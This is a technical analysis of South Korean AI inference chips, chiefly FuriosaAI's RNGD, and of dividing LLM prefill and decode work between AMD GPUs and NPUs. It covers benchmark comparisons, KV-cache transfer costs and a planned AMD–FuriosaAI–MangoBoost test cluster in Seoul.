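FuriosaAI has published several comparisons with Nvidia GPUs. Its own engineers ran the early ones, which appear in the paper by Kim and colleagues and in *FuriosaAI RNGD* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025, FuriosaAI announced the results of a trial run by LG AI Research. FuriosaAI's *Benchmarking RNGD on Backend.AI* (2026) reports the newest comparison, a test with Lablup, which was also at the October roundtable.

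| Test | Model and number format | Load | GPU and launch year | RNGD's output per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 8-bit | 16 requests at once | L40S (2023) | 4.1 times the GPU's |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 8-bit | 32 requests at once | H100 (2022) | 2.7 times |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-J 6B, 8-bit | A standard mix of requests | L40S (2023) | 1.7 times |
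| Choi and colleagues | GPT-J 6B, 8-bit | A standard mix of requests | H100 (2022) | 1.5 times |
| LG AI Research | EXAONE 3.5, format not given | Not given for the comparison | A100 (2020) | 2.25 times |
| FuriosaAI and Lablup | Qwen3-32B, 8-bit | Up to 256 requests at once | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell (2025) | 1.3 to 1.5 times |

RNGD performed better per watt than the H100 in every test, but each H100 card was much faster. In the Llama test, the H100 produced 2,230 tokens a second to RNGD's 1,293, and in the GPT-J test it handled 31.1 queries a second to RNGD's 12.0. A buyer would need two or three RNGD cards to replace one H100, so whether RNGD saves money depends on the price of the cards as well as the electricity bill.

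The Llama results are the least reliable because Kim and colleagues divided each chip's speed by its rated power, having found it difficult to measure how much power the GPUs drew. They also took the GPU speeds from Nvidia's published results. FuriosaAI has since raised RNGD's rated power from 150 to 180 watts, which by itself would cut its advantage in speed per watt over the H100 from 2.7 times to about 2.25.

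Choi and colleagues improved on this by measuring the power of two of the cards, finding that RNGD drew 185 watts and the L40S drew 320. They still assumed the H100 used its full 700 watts. If it used less than about 480, it would have matched or beaten RNGD. Their test came from MLPerf, a widely used set of benchmarks, but MLPerf had not verified the result.

The Llama test also suggests that a large part of RNGD's efficiency advantage in generating answers comes from pairing fast memory with a modest processor, which a company could do without tensor contraction. All the chips ran close to their limits while generating answers, and the faster ones were mostly those with faster memory. RNGD has 8.3 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per rated watt, compared with 4.8 for the H100.

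Tests with long prompts provide better evidence for the contraction design, because arithmetic is usually the bottleneck in reading them. The H100's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic is 3.9 times RNGD's, but it processed a prompt of about 2,000 tokens only 1.8 times as fast, in 36 milliseconds against 65. On those figures, RNGD used its arithmetic units about twice as fully. One model on one card is a narrow basis for a general claim, but the result is what one would expect if the slices work as FuriosaAI intends.

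### LG's trial and the newer GPUs

LG AI Research's trial matters because a customer ran it. The laboratory evaluated the chip for seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Challenger FuriosaAI Scores First Major Customer LG* (2025), and then adopted it for its EXAONE models. LG needed both fast responses and low power use. Four RNGD cards, handling one request at a time, ran the 32-billion-weight version of EXAONE 3.5 at 60 tokens a second with a context window of about 4,000 tokens, and at 50 with a window of about 32,000.

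That speed is comfortably faster than anyone reads but well below what the memory allows. Four cards together could read weights fast enough for about 190 tokens a second at 8 bits, or about 95 at 16 bits. The cards reached either a third or two-thirds of the limit, depending on the number format, which FuriosaAI did not give. Some of the loss probably comes from the cards having to exchange results over PCIe at every layer of the model.

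LG's figure of 2.25 times comes from an outdated comparison. FuriosaAI's announcement mentioned only a "GPU-based solution", but its product page now identifies the GPU as Nvidia's A100, which was already five years old at the time. LG had good reason to compare a new chip with the GPUs it owned, but the result is of little use to a company choosing between new chips. Nvidia claims that its Blackwell systems deliver roughly ten times the computing per watt of its H200, a later version of the H100. Even if the gain in everyday use is much smaller, it could eliminate RNGD's lead over the A100 and the H100.

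The two tests from 2026 use a current Blackwell-generation GPU, the RTX PRO 6000. It is one of Nvidia's cheaper data-center cards and has graphics memory instead of HBM. FuriosaAI argues in *RNGD outperforms RTX Pro 6000 with the latest SDK* (2026) that the card is RNGD's direct competitor, because customers who run models of about 32 billion weights consider such cards the best value. The card is a reasonable comparison for an office chatbot, but the tests don't show how RNGD performs against Nvidia's larger Blackwell chips, which big cloud companies buy.

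FuriosaAI ran the April test itself, using four cards of each type and the model Qwen3-32B. It counted how many users each system could serve at a given speed, then adjusted for the power available in a rack. RNGD served 1.8 times as many users at 20 tokens a second each, and twice as many at 40.

Such counts can change greatly with small changes in speed. A month of software work raised RNGD's total output by 25% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 47% with 32, but the number of users it could serve at the required speed rose from 5.8 to 47.5, presumably because whole batches of requests had been running just below the threshold. FuriosaAI's *RNGD serves up to 7.4× more SLO-compliant users than RTX Pro 6000*, a post with much of the same text, has a far larger multiple in its headline.

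The comparison of full racks has a similar weakness. FuriosaAI fits five of its 3-kilowatt servers into a 15-kilowatt rack, but only two 6.6-kilowatt GPU servers, which leaves 1.8 kilowatts unused. A third GPU server would need a rack that supplies nearly 20 kilowatts. Data centers come in many sizes, so tokens per kilowatt is a fairer measure than users per rack.

The August test with Lablup is the most useful published result. It used the same GPU and model, and compared total output with power draw across a range of loads. With 256 simultaneous requests, the RNGD cards produced 95% as many tokens as the GPUs. Across the tests, they drew 30% to 44% less power. With up to 32 simultaneous requests, they produced the first token in under a second, while the GPUs took more than 2.9 seconds.

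Lablup ran the RNGD cards under Backend.AI, its software for allocating accelerators, and ran the GPUs without it, which if anything should have favored the GPUs. Both companies had a product to promote, so a test by a customer or an independent laboratory would be more convincing. Still, an advantage of 1.3 to 1.5 times over a current GPU is believable and would be useful in a data center with no spare power.

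None of these tests includes an AMD GPU. AMD needs to know which jobs RNGD does more cheaply than an Instinct GPU, and a comparison with Nvidia's cards can give only a rough idea.

### What outside programmers found

An engineering contest in September 2026 showed how much RNGD's speed depends on its software. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026), an engineer at the cloud company Fluidstack describes using AI agents to write kernels for the chip. A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a model. Contestants had to write three kernels from a single layer of Google's Gemma 4 12B. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and worked for 12 days.

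Their three kernels ran on average 9.3 times as fast as the organizers' starting versions and ranked seventh among entries from 79 teams. Each took at most 1.25 times as long as the chip needs to read the weights alone, which left little room for improvement. The result confirms that well-written programs can bring the chip close to the limit set by its memory speed. But the starting versions were slow, and there is no reason to think that FuriosaAI's commercial software is nine times slower than it could be.

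Getting there was also hard. Chun describes the chip and its programming language as sparsely documented, so the agents had to discover many of the rules by trial and error, and ended up with a list of 141. They could learn some of the facts they needed only by measuring. For example, the chip has two clusters of compute units, but using both to load weights was only 1.47 times as fast as using one, because the clusters share part of the route to memory. A customer running a popular model would rarely meet these problems, since FuriosaAI supplies compiled versions, but they matter more to a company with an unusual model of its own.

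### RNGD in production

TSMC began mass production of RNGD in January 2026. FuriosaAI expected to receive 20,000 chips during the year and two to three times as many in 2027, according to its *Furiosa RNGD powers AI-generated overviews for millions of users on Daum* (2026). At 180 watts each, 20,000 cards would draw 3.6 megawatts. AMD's agreement with OpenAI covers 6 gigawatts of GPUs, more than 1,600 times as much. At such a small volume, RNGD could fill a gap in AMD's range without noticeably reducing AMD's GPU sales.

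The largest public service known to use the chip is Daum, a South Korean web portal that shows AI-written summaries above its search results. Solar, a language model from Upstage, which was also at the roundtable, writes the summaries. In July 2026 RNGD was generating about 500 million tokens a day for Daum, an average of 5,800 a second. In the April test, four cards running Qwen3-32B produced about 1,500 tokens a second while handling 64 requests at once. The comparison is rough because Solar is a different model and search traffic has peaks, but it suggests that Daum needs dozens of cards rather than thousands.

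Running on Daum is a better demonstration of FuriosaAI's RNGD chip than any laboratory test, because users notice when answers are late or the service fails. FuriosaAI says RNGD matches the throughput of Nvidia's H200 on Daum and cuts the total cost of ownership by at least half, but it has not published the number of cards, the load or the prices behind either claim.

Companies can also rent RNGD chips through the cloud of Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, which began offering them in July (FuriosaAI, 2026). In September FuriosaAI opened a subsidiary in Singapore to sell the chip and support customers in the rest of Asia.

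### HyperAccel's chip for language models

HyperAccel, which grew out of research at KAIST, designs chips only for language models. *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the company's chip as having a dataflow architecture. In this design, numbers stream from memory through a chain of arithmetic units, each passing its result directly to the next. HyperAccel calls the chip an LPU, short for latency processing unit. It is unrelated to Groq's LPU, which stands for language processing unit.

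The chain suits generating answers, when the chip must read all the weights in a predictable order for every token. HyperAccel tries to give the chip just enough arithmetic hardware to keep up with its memory, since any more would sit idle. It first tested the idea on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. AMD is a leading supplier of FPGAs.

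HyperAccel chose Samsung's 4-nanometer process and LPDDR, the type of memory found in phones, for its production chip. LPDDR is cheaper than HBM and easier to buy while Nvidia and AMD want all the HBM they can get. A chip with LPDDR can hold a large model at low cost, but it will usually produce fewer tokens a second because LPDDR is much slower than HBM. HyperAccel's chip could suit companies with modest traffic, and it would be less of a rival to Instinct than RNGD is.

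HyperAccel was aiming for mass production in 2026. Its early published results came from FPGA prototypes and simulations, which are less reliable evidence of performance than the tests on finished RNGD cards.

### DEEPX and Mobilint in small machines

DEEPX's main product, the DX-M1, does up to 25 trillion 8-bit operations a second and draws about 5 watts at most. Samsung makes it on a 5-nanometer process, and production began in 2025. Customers can buy it on a module that has 4 gigabytes of LPDDR5 memory and is the size of a stick of gum. RNGD has about 20 times the peak speed, but it uses about 36 times the power and would drain a small robot's battery in minutes.

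A typical job for the DX-M1 is spotting people in camera footage or defects on a production line. Many vision models do this by sliding a small set of weights across the whole picture, so the chip uses each weight thousands of times after reading it once. These models can therefore run well on slow, cheap memory. Large language models need far more memory, and only the smallest fit in 4 gigabytes.

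Mobilint's ARIES is a larger chip that does up to 80 trillion operations a second at around 25 watts. It uses LPDDR4X memory and comes on a card for PCs and small servers. Samsung makes it on an older 14-nanometer process. Mobilint also designs REGULUS, a chip for drones, robots and cameras that uses about 3 watts. REGULUS has its own CPU, so it may not need one from AMD.

In PCs, the Korean chips would compete with the NPUs in AMD's own Ryzen AI chips. AMD rates the NPUs in recent models at 50 trillion operations a second or more, at least twice the speed of the DX-M1. They also share memory with the CPU and GPU (*HeteroMosaic*, 2026), so they can work on data without first copying it to a separate card. A laptop maker that uses these chips has little reason to add a DEEPX module.

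The Korean chips have a better chance alongside AMD's embedded processors, many of which have no NPU. A factory could add a DX-M1 to an existing control computer. ARIES might suit a shop or a hospital that has more video than a built-in NPU can handle. These uses would help AMD sell processors, but they have little to do with the data-center system the science ministry wants to build.

### Memory, storage and data search

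Three other companies at the roundtable make hardware that would support the accelerators in an AMD server. Panmnesia designs switches and controllers for CXL, a standard that uses the same wiring as PCIe but lets a CPU treat memory on another device almost like its own. A CPU has a fixed number of connections for ordinary memory, and CXL can add more memory once those are full. A switch also lets several servers share a pool of memory, so that one server does not run short while another has memory unused. AMD's EPYC processors already support CXL. Memory attached through CXL responds more slowly than memory beside the CPU, so it best suits data that the server needs only occasionally, such as the KV cache of a user who has paused mid-conversation.

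FADU's controllers manage where a solid-state drive stores data on its flash chips, correct errors and handle requests from the CPU. A good controller would let an AMD server load a new model into its accelerators faster and with less power.

Dnotitia is developing a chip for vector search, which finds documents by meaning. The software turns each document into a list of numbers and looks for the lists closest to the one for the user's question. A chatbot can then base its answer on a company's own files. In an AMD server, the EPYC processor would normally do this search. Dnotitia's chip would take it over, which should help most with collections of many millions of documents.

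## Dividing AI inference among CPUs, GPUs and NPUs

A language model handles a chatbot request in two stages. It first processes the prompt (prefill), then generates the answer token by token (decode). The stages have different hardware requirements, so an operator can split a single request by running prefill on a GPU and decode on an NPU.

Operators already divide requests this way among identical GPUs, because a long prompt would otherwise delay other users' answers on the same chip. The practice is now standard in the industry, as Hadidi writes in *Should You Split Decode?* (2026), and popular model-serving programs support it. AMD and its Korean partners would add a second kind of accelerator to this arrangement.

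### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

During prefill, the accelerator has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process all the tokens together. It reads a block of weights from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, so prefill speed depends mostly on how many calculations the chip can do per second.

Decode is different because each new token depends on the one before it. With a single user, the accelerator does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it reads. A chip with RNGD's arithmetic speed and memory could do about 340 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. At one byte per weight, it would use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity, so decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

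Park, Lee and colleagues compared prefill and decode on Nvidia's A100 in *HAWK* (2026). One of the model's operations used up to 93% of the capacity of the GPU's matrix units in prefill, but no more than 36% in decode. The GPU drew about the same power in both stages, so it used more energy per useful calculation in decode.

The KV cache connects the two stages. At every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which the model compares with later tokens, and a value, which holds the information it passes to them. These do not change afterwards, so the accelerator stores them. Prefill fills the cache for the whole prompt, and decode reads it for each new token and adds an entry.

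If a GPU does the prefill and an NPU does the decode, the request goes through five steps:

1. The CPU turns the prompt into tokens and chooses a GPU and an NPU with room for the request.
2. The GPU processes the prompt, fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer.
3. Network cards copy the cache from the GPU's memory to the NPU's.
4. The NPU produces the rest of the answer.
5. The CPU turns the tokens back into text and sends it to the user.

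### A worked example

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and 80 layers, like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are separate sets of keys and values, and every key or value in a set consists of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for one token takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A prompt of 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article, produces a cache of 3.3 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 66 milliseconds over a link that carries 400 gigabits a second, and 262 milliseconds at 100 gigabits a second.

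The prefill requires about two operations per weight for each token, or 1.4 quadrillion operations, plus some more for attention. A group of GPUs that sustains 2 quadrillion operations a second would take about 0.7 seconds. The faster link would add about a tenth to that time and the slower one more than a third, but this added delay occurs only once per request.

Now suppose eight accelerators, each with RNGD's memory bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes a second, generate the answer. At one byte per weight, they must read 70 gigabytes of weights at a combined 12 terabytes a second, so each decode step takes at least 5.8 milliseconds. Reading the user's cache adds 0.3 milliseconds.

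Batching, or serving several users at once, spreads the reading of the weights over all their answers. But each user has a separate cache, which the accelerators must also read. If every user has a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the best possible speeds are:

| Users at once | Reading weights | Reading caches | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 ms | 0.3 ms | 164 | 164 |
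| 16 | 5.8 ms | 4.4 ms | 98 | 1,570 |
| 64 | 5.8 ms | 17.5 ms | 43 | 2,750 |

Increasing the number of users from 1 to 16 raises total output almost tenfold. A further increase to 64 raises it by only three-quarters and cuts the speed of each user's answer by more than half. The accelerators also run out of memory, since eight 48-gigabyte cards could hold only the weights and about 95 such caches.

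Batching also makes the link's speed more important. With 64 users and answers of 500 tokens, the accelerators finish about 5.5 requests a second, so the GPUs must send them 5.5 new caches a second, which takes 144 gigabits a second. A link of 100 gigabits a second would be too slow, even though it would delay a single user by only a quarter of a second.

Real systems fall well short of these limits, as RNGD did in LG's trial.

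### What the CPU does

The CPU is involved in a request from beginning to end. It keeps track of which accelerator holds which cache, adds new requests to the batch as others finish, and launches programs on the accelerators. In some systems it also picks each token, using scores the accelerator calculates for every possible next token. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) describes a test of GroqRack, a system built from 72 of Groq's inference cards. A CPU picked each token and passed it to the other servers before the cards could start on the next one. The whole cycle took about 3 milliseconds, so even a short delay at the CPU would have slowed the answer noticeably.

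CPUs are less involved in transferring the cache than they once were. In early systems the CPU managed every movement of data, according to *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026). In newer ones, network cards read and write the accelerators' memory directly, a method called remote direct memory access (RDMA). Park and colleagues found that copying a cache between two groups of GPUs through the CPUs' memory took 1.8 to 5.3 times as long as sending it directly.

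A shared pool of CXL memory could replace the network transfer. The GPU would write the cache to the pool, and any decode accelerator could read it. Panmnesia's CXL switches could be part of such a system.

### Other ways to divide the work

The easiest way to divide inference is to send whole requests to different chips. A company might answer simple questions with a small model on NPUs and send difficult ones to a large model on GPUs. It could also use the NPUs for supporting jobs, such as transcribing speech or filtering out abusive messages. No cache has to move between chips, so slow links and incompatible chips cause little trouble. The operator mainly needs software that can manage both kinds of chip, and FuriosaAI points out that Lablup's Backend.AI already does this. This is probably the quickest way for a Korean NPU to do useful work beside AMD's GPUs. This approach saves little,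 though, if most requests need the large model.

A more complex method divides each layer of the model. A layer consists of attention and a feed-forward network, which holds most of the weights. During decode, attention reads a separate cache for each user, while all users share the feed-forward weights. Attention therefore needs a lot of memory, but the feed-forward network can run on a chip with less memory if that memory is very fast. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) finds a similar mismatch between the two parts in prefill, and proposes four groups of chips, one for each part of a layer in each stage.

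But data must cross between the groups twice in every layer, or 160 times per token in the 80-layer model above. A 10-microsecond delay at each crossing would add 1.6 milliseconds to every decode step, unless the chips could work on other users' tokens in the meantime. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, nevertheless reports using the method on nearly 10,000 GPUs, and Nvidia has designed a system that combines its GPUs with Groq's chips in this way.

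Hadidi compared this method with an ordinary prefill/decode split in a computer model covering four types of accelerator, with the same power budget for both systems. Separating attention brought no reliable advantage, and its largest lead arose because the budget happened to have room for one more group of prefill chips. Doubling the decode chips' memory bandwidth shortened the time per token by 39% to 49%, while doubling their arithmetic speed shortened it by at most 1.8%. Hadidi, who wrote the paper independently while working in the AI chip industry, had to estimate the properties of some unreleased chips, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the result gives AMD and its partners good reason to try the simpler prefill/decode split first.

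In a third method, speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking resembles prefill, since the large model reads its weights once for several tokens. If it accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, a round with *k* drafted tokens produces on average

(1 − *a*ᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − *a*)

tokens. With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens for a single pass through the large model's weights.

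An NPU could run the small model and send the GPU only the drafted tokens, which take up a few bytes rather than gigabytes. But the two chips would have to wait for each other in every round unless they had other users' requests to work on. Many newer methods also draft from the large model's intermediate results, which is easiest on the chip that already holds them. The team behind vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has published measurements of five drafting methods on AMD GPUs, according to AI Founders' *vLLM Ships Validated Speculative Decoding Playbooks for AMD GPUs* (2026). Some of these methods use the large model's intermediate results. An NPU would have to do better than an AMD GPU that does its own drafting.

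### Slow links

A slow link can add more time than the better chip saves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PDD*, studied AI agents' requests whose prefill and decode ran in different data centers. Many of these requests had long prompts and short answers. The cache took 1 to 20 seconds to arrive, which was 43% to 56% of the total time for requests with answers of up to 500 tokens.

They found two ways to reduce the delay from sending the cache to the decode chips. An agent resends mostly the same text at each step, so the decode chips can keep the old part of the cache and receive only the new part. If 90% of the text is old, this cuts the traffic to a tenth. For requests with a lot of new text, a few chips next to the prefill GPUs start generating the answer while the cache is still being sent. The remote chips then take over and use the tokens generated so far to rebuild the missing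 part of the cache.

Even inside one server, the transfer can slow inference if the software is poor. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) reports a test of vLLM on a server with eight of AMD's MI300X GPUs, four for each stage. Moving the cache reduced throughput by a factor of 1.4 on average and nearly doubled the wait for the first token. vLLM's *Next-Level Inference* reports that with AMD's own transfer software on the same kind of server, splitting the stages raised goodput to 2.5 times its previous level. Goodput counts only the requests that meet a speed target. The two tests measured different things, but they suggest that a split can help or hurt on the same hardware. A mixed system also has to beat GPUs that already divide the work well.

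### Incompatible caches

Chips from different companies usually store a cache differently. A GPU spreads the cache over its memory in small, regular pieces, and a program can treat it as one continuous block. The Tenstorrent NPU in Park and colleagues' experiment cuts the cache into tiles and assigns each tile to one of eight memory channels, according to where the chip will need it.

Sending each 256-byte piece of the cache directly to its place would have taken about 80,000 network requests for a 64-token prompt. The researchers also tried sending the cache as a single block and sorting it on arrival, but the block filled one memory channel, and the NPU ran out of usable memory while the other seven channels still had space.

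They had the GPU rearrange the cache first, so that each channel's data was together. The network cards then copied each part into a matching buffer on the NPU. Their results imply that a cache of about 8,000 tokens took around 0.4 seconds to transfer, within 1% of the time for a transfer between two groups of GPUs. Sending it through the CPUs' memory took about 11 seconds. The link could in theory have carried that cache in 0.1 seconds, so the transfer times in the worked example above are also optimistic.

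The software also has to regroup the cache during the transfer if the numbers of GPUs and NPUs differ. Four GPUs would each hold two of the example model's eight key-value heads, while eight NPUs would each hold one. AMD's transfer software can already regroup the cache between groups of AMD GPUs, according to LMSYS's *Win on TCO* (2026). *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) describes a system that needed a special module to make data compatible between GPUs from different companies.

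The GPU and NPU may also use different number formats. If the GPU writes 2-byte values and the NPU uses 1-byte values, one of them has to convert the cache. Converting before the transfer halves the traffic but loses some precision. There are also several 8-bit formats in which the same bits stand for different numbers, so copying them without conversion would make the answer wrong. Operators therefore have to check the quality of the answers as well as their speed. Park and colleagues checked quality with a standard measure of summaries, and the mixed system scored between 2.3% lower and 3.1% higher than the GPUs, depending on the version of the measure.

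### Idle chips

The number of chips an operator needs for each stage depends on how long the prompts and answers are. In the worked example with 64 users, the decode accelerators finish 5.5 requests a second, which requires enough GPUs to read 55,000 prompt tokens a second. If answers grow from 500 tokens to 1,000, the accelerators finish half as many requests, and half of the GPUs' capacity goes unused. If prompts grow longer instead, the accelerators may have to wait for the GPUs.

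*Cronus* (2025) describes two problems in systems that combine fast and slow GPUs. If the fast GPUs do the prefill, they are sometimes idle while decode catches up. Giving prefill to the slow GPUs makes users wait longer for the first token, and long prompts then delay the whole system.

An operator with identical GPUs can move some of them between prefill and decode. A mixed system is less flexible because an NPU chosen for decode may be bad at prefill. Usami and colleagues suggest that GPUs can still take on extra decode work when the NPUs are full. Hadidi estimates that a hardware design chosen too early loses 36% of its potential goodput in the median case as models and conditions change, but only 9% if the operator readjusts the groups of chips and how the model runs on them. Software that makes such changes easy may be worth as much as a somewhat better chip.

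### When a mixed system costs less

A fair comparison sets the mixed system against GPUs that already divide prefill from decode. Both systems then use the same GPUs for prefill, so that cost cancels out. Let *C* be the hourly cost of a decode chip, including its share of the server, electricity and cooling, and let *T* be the number of tokens it produces in an hour. The mixed system is cheaper per token when

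*C*(NPU) / *T*(NPU) + *X* < *C*(GPU) / *T*(GPU)

Here *X* is the extra cost per token of using two kinds of chip, such as additional network equipment and engineers' wages.

An NPU can satisfy this condition without being faster than a GPU. If it produces half as many tokens, its hourly cost must be less than half the GPU's by enough to cover *X*. The figures for *T* must include idle time, and both systems must meet the same latency targets for the first token and each later one. These targets can change the outcome because they determine how many users can share a chip. In the worked example, a service with a target of 90 tokens a second per user could serve about 16 users at once and produce 1,570 tokens a second in total. With a target of 40, it could serve 64 users and produce 2,750 tokens a second, which would reduce the cost per token by more than 40%.

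The engineering cost per token depends heavily on the size of the service. If a company spent $2 million a year on engineers who keep the two kinds of chip working together, the work would cost 20 cents per million tokens at 10 trillion tokens a year. The Daum search summaries that run on RNGD amount to less than 0.2 trillion tokens a year, so the same team would cost about $11 per million. A small company therefore needs somebody else to do this work and spread the cost among many customers. AMD, FuriosaAI or the South Korean government could do so.

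The GPU on the right-hand side would in this case be AMD's, and some AMD GPUs are good at decode. In a cost model by the start-up Gimlet Labs, AMD's MI300X, Nvidia's B200 and Intel's Gaudi 3 offer the best value in memory bandwidth, according to Momento's *prefill and decode want different chips the economics finally agree*. For a workload dominated by decode, the model gave a cost advantage over unsplit GPUs of up to 4 times when B200s were combined with Gaudi 3s, and about 2.5 times when the work was split among B200s alone. Gimlet Labs' *Splitting LLM inference across different hardware platforms* thus attributes most of the gain to the split and a smaller but substantial part to the second kind of chip. These figures are calculations that depend on the prices the model assumes.

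### Experiments with mixed accelerators

In 2026, the American chipmaker Cerebras put into production the first such system known to combine AMD's GPUs with another company's accelerators in a public service. The system uses AMD Instinct GPUs for prefill and Cerebras's own CS-3 systems for decode, according to *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026). The table compares Talpade's account with three other studies.

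| Study | Prefill | Decode | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talpade | AMD Instinct | Cerebras CS-3 | CS-3 for both stages | 5 times the output per megawatt |
| Park and colleagues | 4 Nvidia A100 | 4 Tenstorrent p150a | A100 for both stages | 1.15 to 1.26 times the output per watt |
| Wang and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H200, mostly in a second data center | One type of GPU in one data center | Up to 37.5% better benefit-cost ratio |
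| Usami and colleagues | 1 Nvidia A100 | 72 Groq cards | Either system alone | Faster answers, by calculation |

Cerebras measured its gain on 14 November 2026, before and after switching on the new arrangement for customers using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The speed of each answer stayed the same. If nothing else changed, a fivefold gain means prompts had taken up at least four-fifths of the CS-3s' capacity. Cerebras had already given the same figure in July for a pairing with AMD's Helios rack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026).

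Cerebras compared the mixed system with its own chips, not with AMD's GPUs. That comparison is reasonable for its customers, who pay for very fast answers that GPUs alone could not provide. But it does not show that adding a CS-3 makes an AMD system cheaper at ordinary speeds, where an NPU like RNGD would have to compete. The mixed system is still evidence that AMD's GPUs can pass caches to a very different chip reliably enough for paying customers.

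Park and colleagues' experiment is closer to what AMD and the Korean companies are considering, because the NPU is a fairly cheap card that saves money and power. They ran Llama 3.1 70B with the two stages on separate servers connected by a 200-gigabit link. In a chatbot test, the mixed system produced nearly as many tokens as the GPUs, and 26% more per watt. In a test of summarizing longer documents, it produced 8% fewer tokens but 15% more per watt.

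The saving is less certain than it looks from those figures. The researchers could measure the power of only the NPU's processor, not its memory, and they used a simulator to estimate the GPU processor's power. When they replaced the A100s used for decode with H100s, which date from 2022, the mixed system's advantage per watt shrank to 4%. The load was also light, with eight accelerators together producing only about 90 tokens a second in the chatbot test, far less than a busy service would expect from them.

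They also report that the mixed system produced about twice as many tokens per dollar of hardware. Almost all of this advantage comes from the price of the decode cards, $1,400 for the NPU and $7,000 for the A100, and the calculation excludes the servers. If each of the two servers cost $20,000 without its cards, the advantage in the chatbot test would fall from 2.03 times to about 1.36. That would still be a worthwhile saving, but it would have to cover the cost of the extra engineering.

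Usami and colleagues measured each stage separately and then calculated how a combined system would perform. With a 7-billion-weight model and a single user, Groq's cards took about 3 milliseconds per token in decode, against 12 to 14 for the A100. The GPU was about 40 times as fast at prefill. Combining them would give the quickest complete answer when

prompt length × transfer time per token < answer length × time saved per token

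Even over a 25-gigabit link, the answer would only have to be longer than about a fiftieth of the prompt. But this condition accounts only for speed, not cost. The Groq system used 72 cards and could serve one user at a time, while the single GPU produced more total tokens once it served more than four users.

Some NPUs are better suited to prefill than to decode. Wang and colleagues tested systems from five unnamed companies against a server with eight H100s, and three of the five did relatively better at prefill. At decode, one system was more than twice as fast as the H100s, and the other four reached between 3.5% and 56% of the H100s' speed. The Korean software company Moreh has used Tenstorrent chips for prefill beside GPUs, the opposite of Park and colleagues' arrangement. It did so to reduce the need for expensive HBM, according to ohsem.me's *moreh demonstrates production ready llm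 inference on tenstorrent galaxy* (2026). AMD's partners will have to measure both stages on each Korean chip before they decide which work to assign to it.

None of these experiments used AMD GPUs with Korean NPUs. Most of Park's colleagues work at ETRI, a South Korean government research institute, but the team chose Tenstorrent's NPU because it was the only one that they knew of with open software that allowed the changes they needed. FuriosaAI's software for RNGD can separate prefill from decode, according to *Furiosa SDK 2026.1*, but that does not mean an RNGD card can use a cache from an AMD GPU. AMD, FuriosaAI and MangoBoost plan to test how well their chips work together in the Seoul cluster, 권 reported, so the first measurements will come in spring 2027 at the earliest.

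## The test cluster planned for Seoul and the software it needs

AMD, FuriosaAI and MangoBoost signed an MOU on 4 November 2026 to build a cluster of linked servers that combines chips from all three companies. Keith Strier of AMD said they would build it in Seoul in spring 2027. According to 권, it will be the first installation to use AMD's EPYC CPUs and Instinct GPUs with a Korean NPU.

AMD will provide the CPUs and GPUs, and FuriosaAI will provide RNGD chips to take over some of the GPUs' calculations. MangoBoost will supply its BoostX DPUs and tune the software. The companies want to test how well the chips work together and how the system performs on real AI tasks. Kwon reported that they are considering MangoBoost's infrastructure in Seoul as the site but had not settled on it when they signed.

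The announcement did not give the number of chips, the budget, the owner of the machines or the models they will run. It also did not specify which Instinct GPU the cluster will use. That choice could decide how useful RNGD looks, because an NPU that compares well with an older GPU could easily lose to a newer one. In a standard test, a server with AMD's MI355X produced 3.1 times as many tokens as one with the previous model, the MI325X, had in earlier results, according to Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark*.

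One server of each kind is enough to test whether an RNGD card can continue an answer that an Instinct GPU has started, but the partners would need many more servers and a steady stream of requests to learn how often chips sit idle as traffic changes.

The partners have not said how they will divide the work between GPU and NPU. MangoBoost has been more specific about a similar project with Preferred Networks, a Japanese company that designs the MN-Core AI processor. They signed an MOU in November and are studying a system that runs prefill on GPUs and decode on MN-Core, according to *망고부스트, 日 AI 반도체 기업과 맞손…AI 추론 인프라 효율 높인다* (김, 2026). They will start with simulations and move to real hardware when they have a prototype of the next MN-Core chip, the L1000. The Seoul partners may well try the same split, and they can skip the simulation stage because RNGD is already in mass production.

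FuriosaAI and MangoBoost also have a head start. Digital Today reported that they agreed in January 2026 to develop data-center technology together. MangoBoost has signed a similar agreement with HyperAccel, according to VentureSquare's *HyperExcel and MangoBoost Sign MOU to Advance AI Infrastructure*. MangoBoost does not make an accelerator, so it can work with rival chip designers and gain no matter which of them succeeds.

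### MangoBoost and its DPU

Researchers from Seoul National University founded MangoBoost in 2022, and the company is now based in Bellevue, Washington. It has worked with AMD for about three years. Besides BoostX, it sells a GPU server called Alphonso, a storage server called Kesar, and LLMBoost, a program for running language models.

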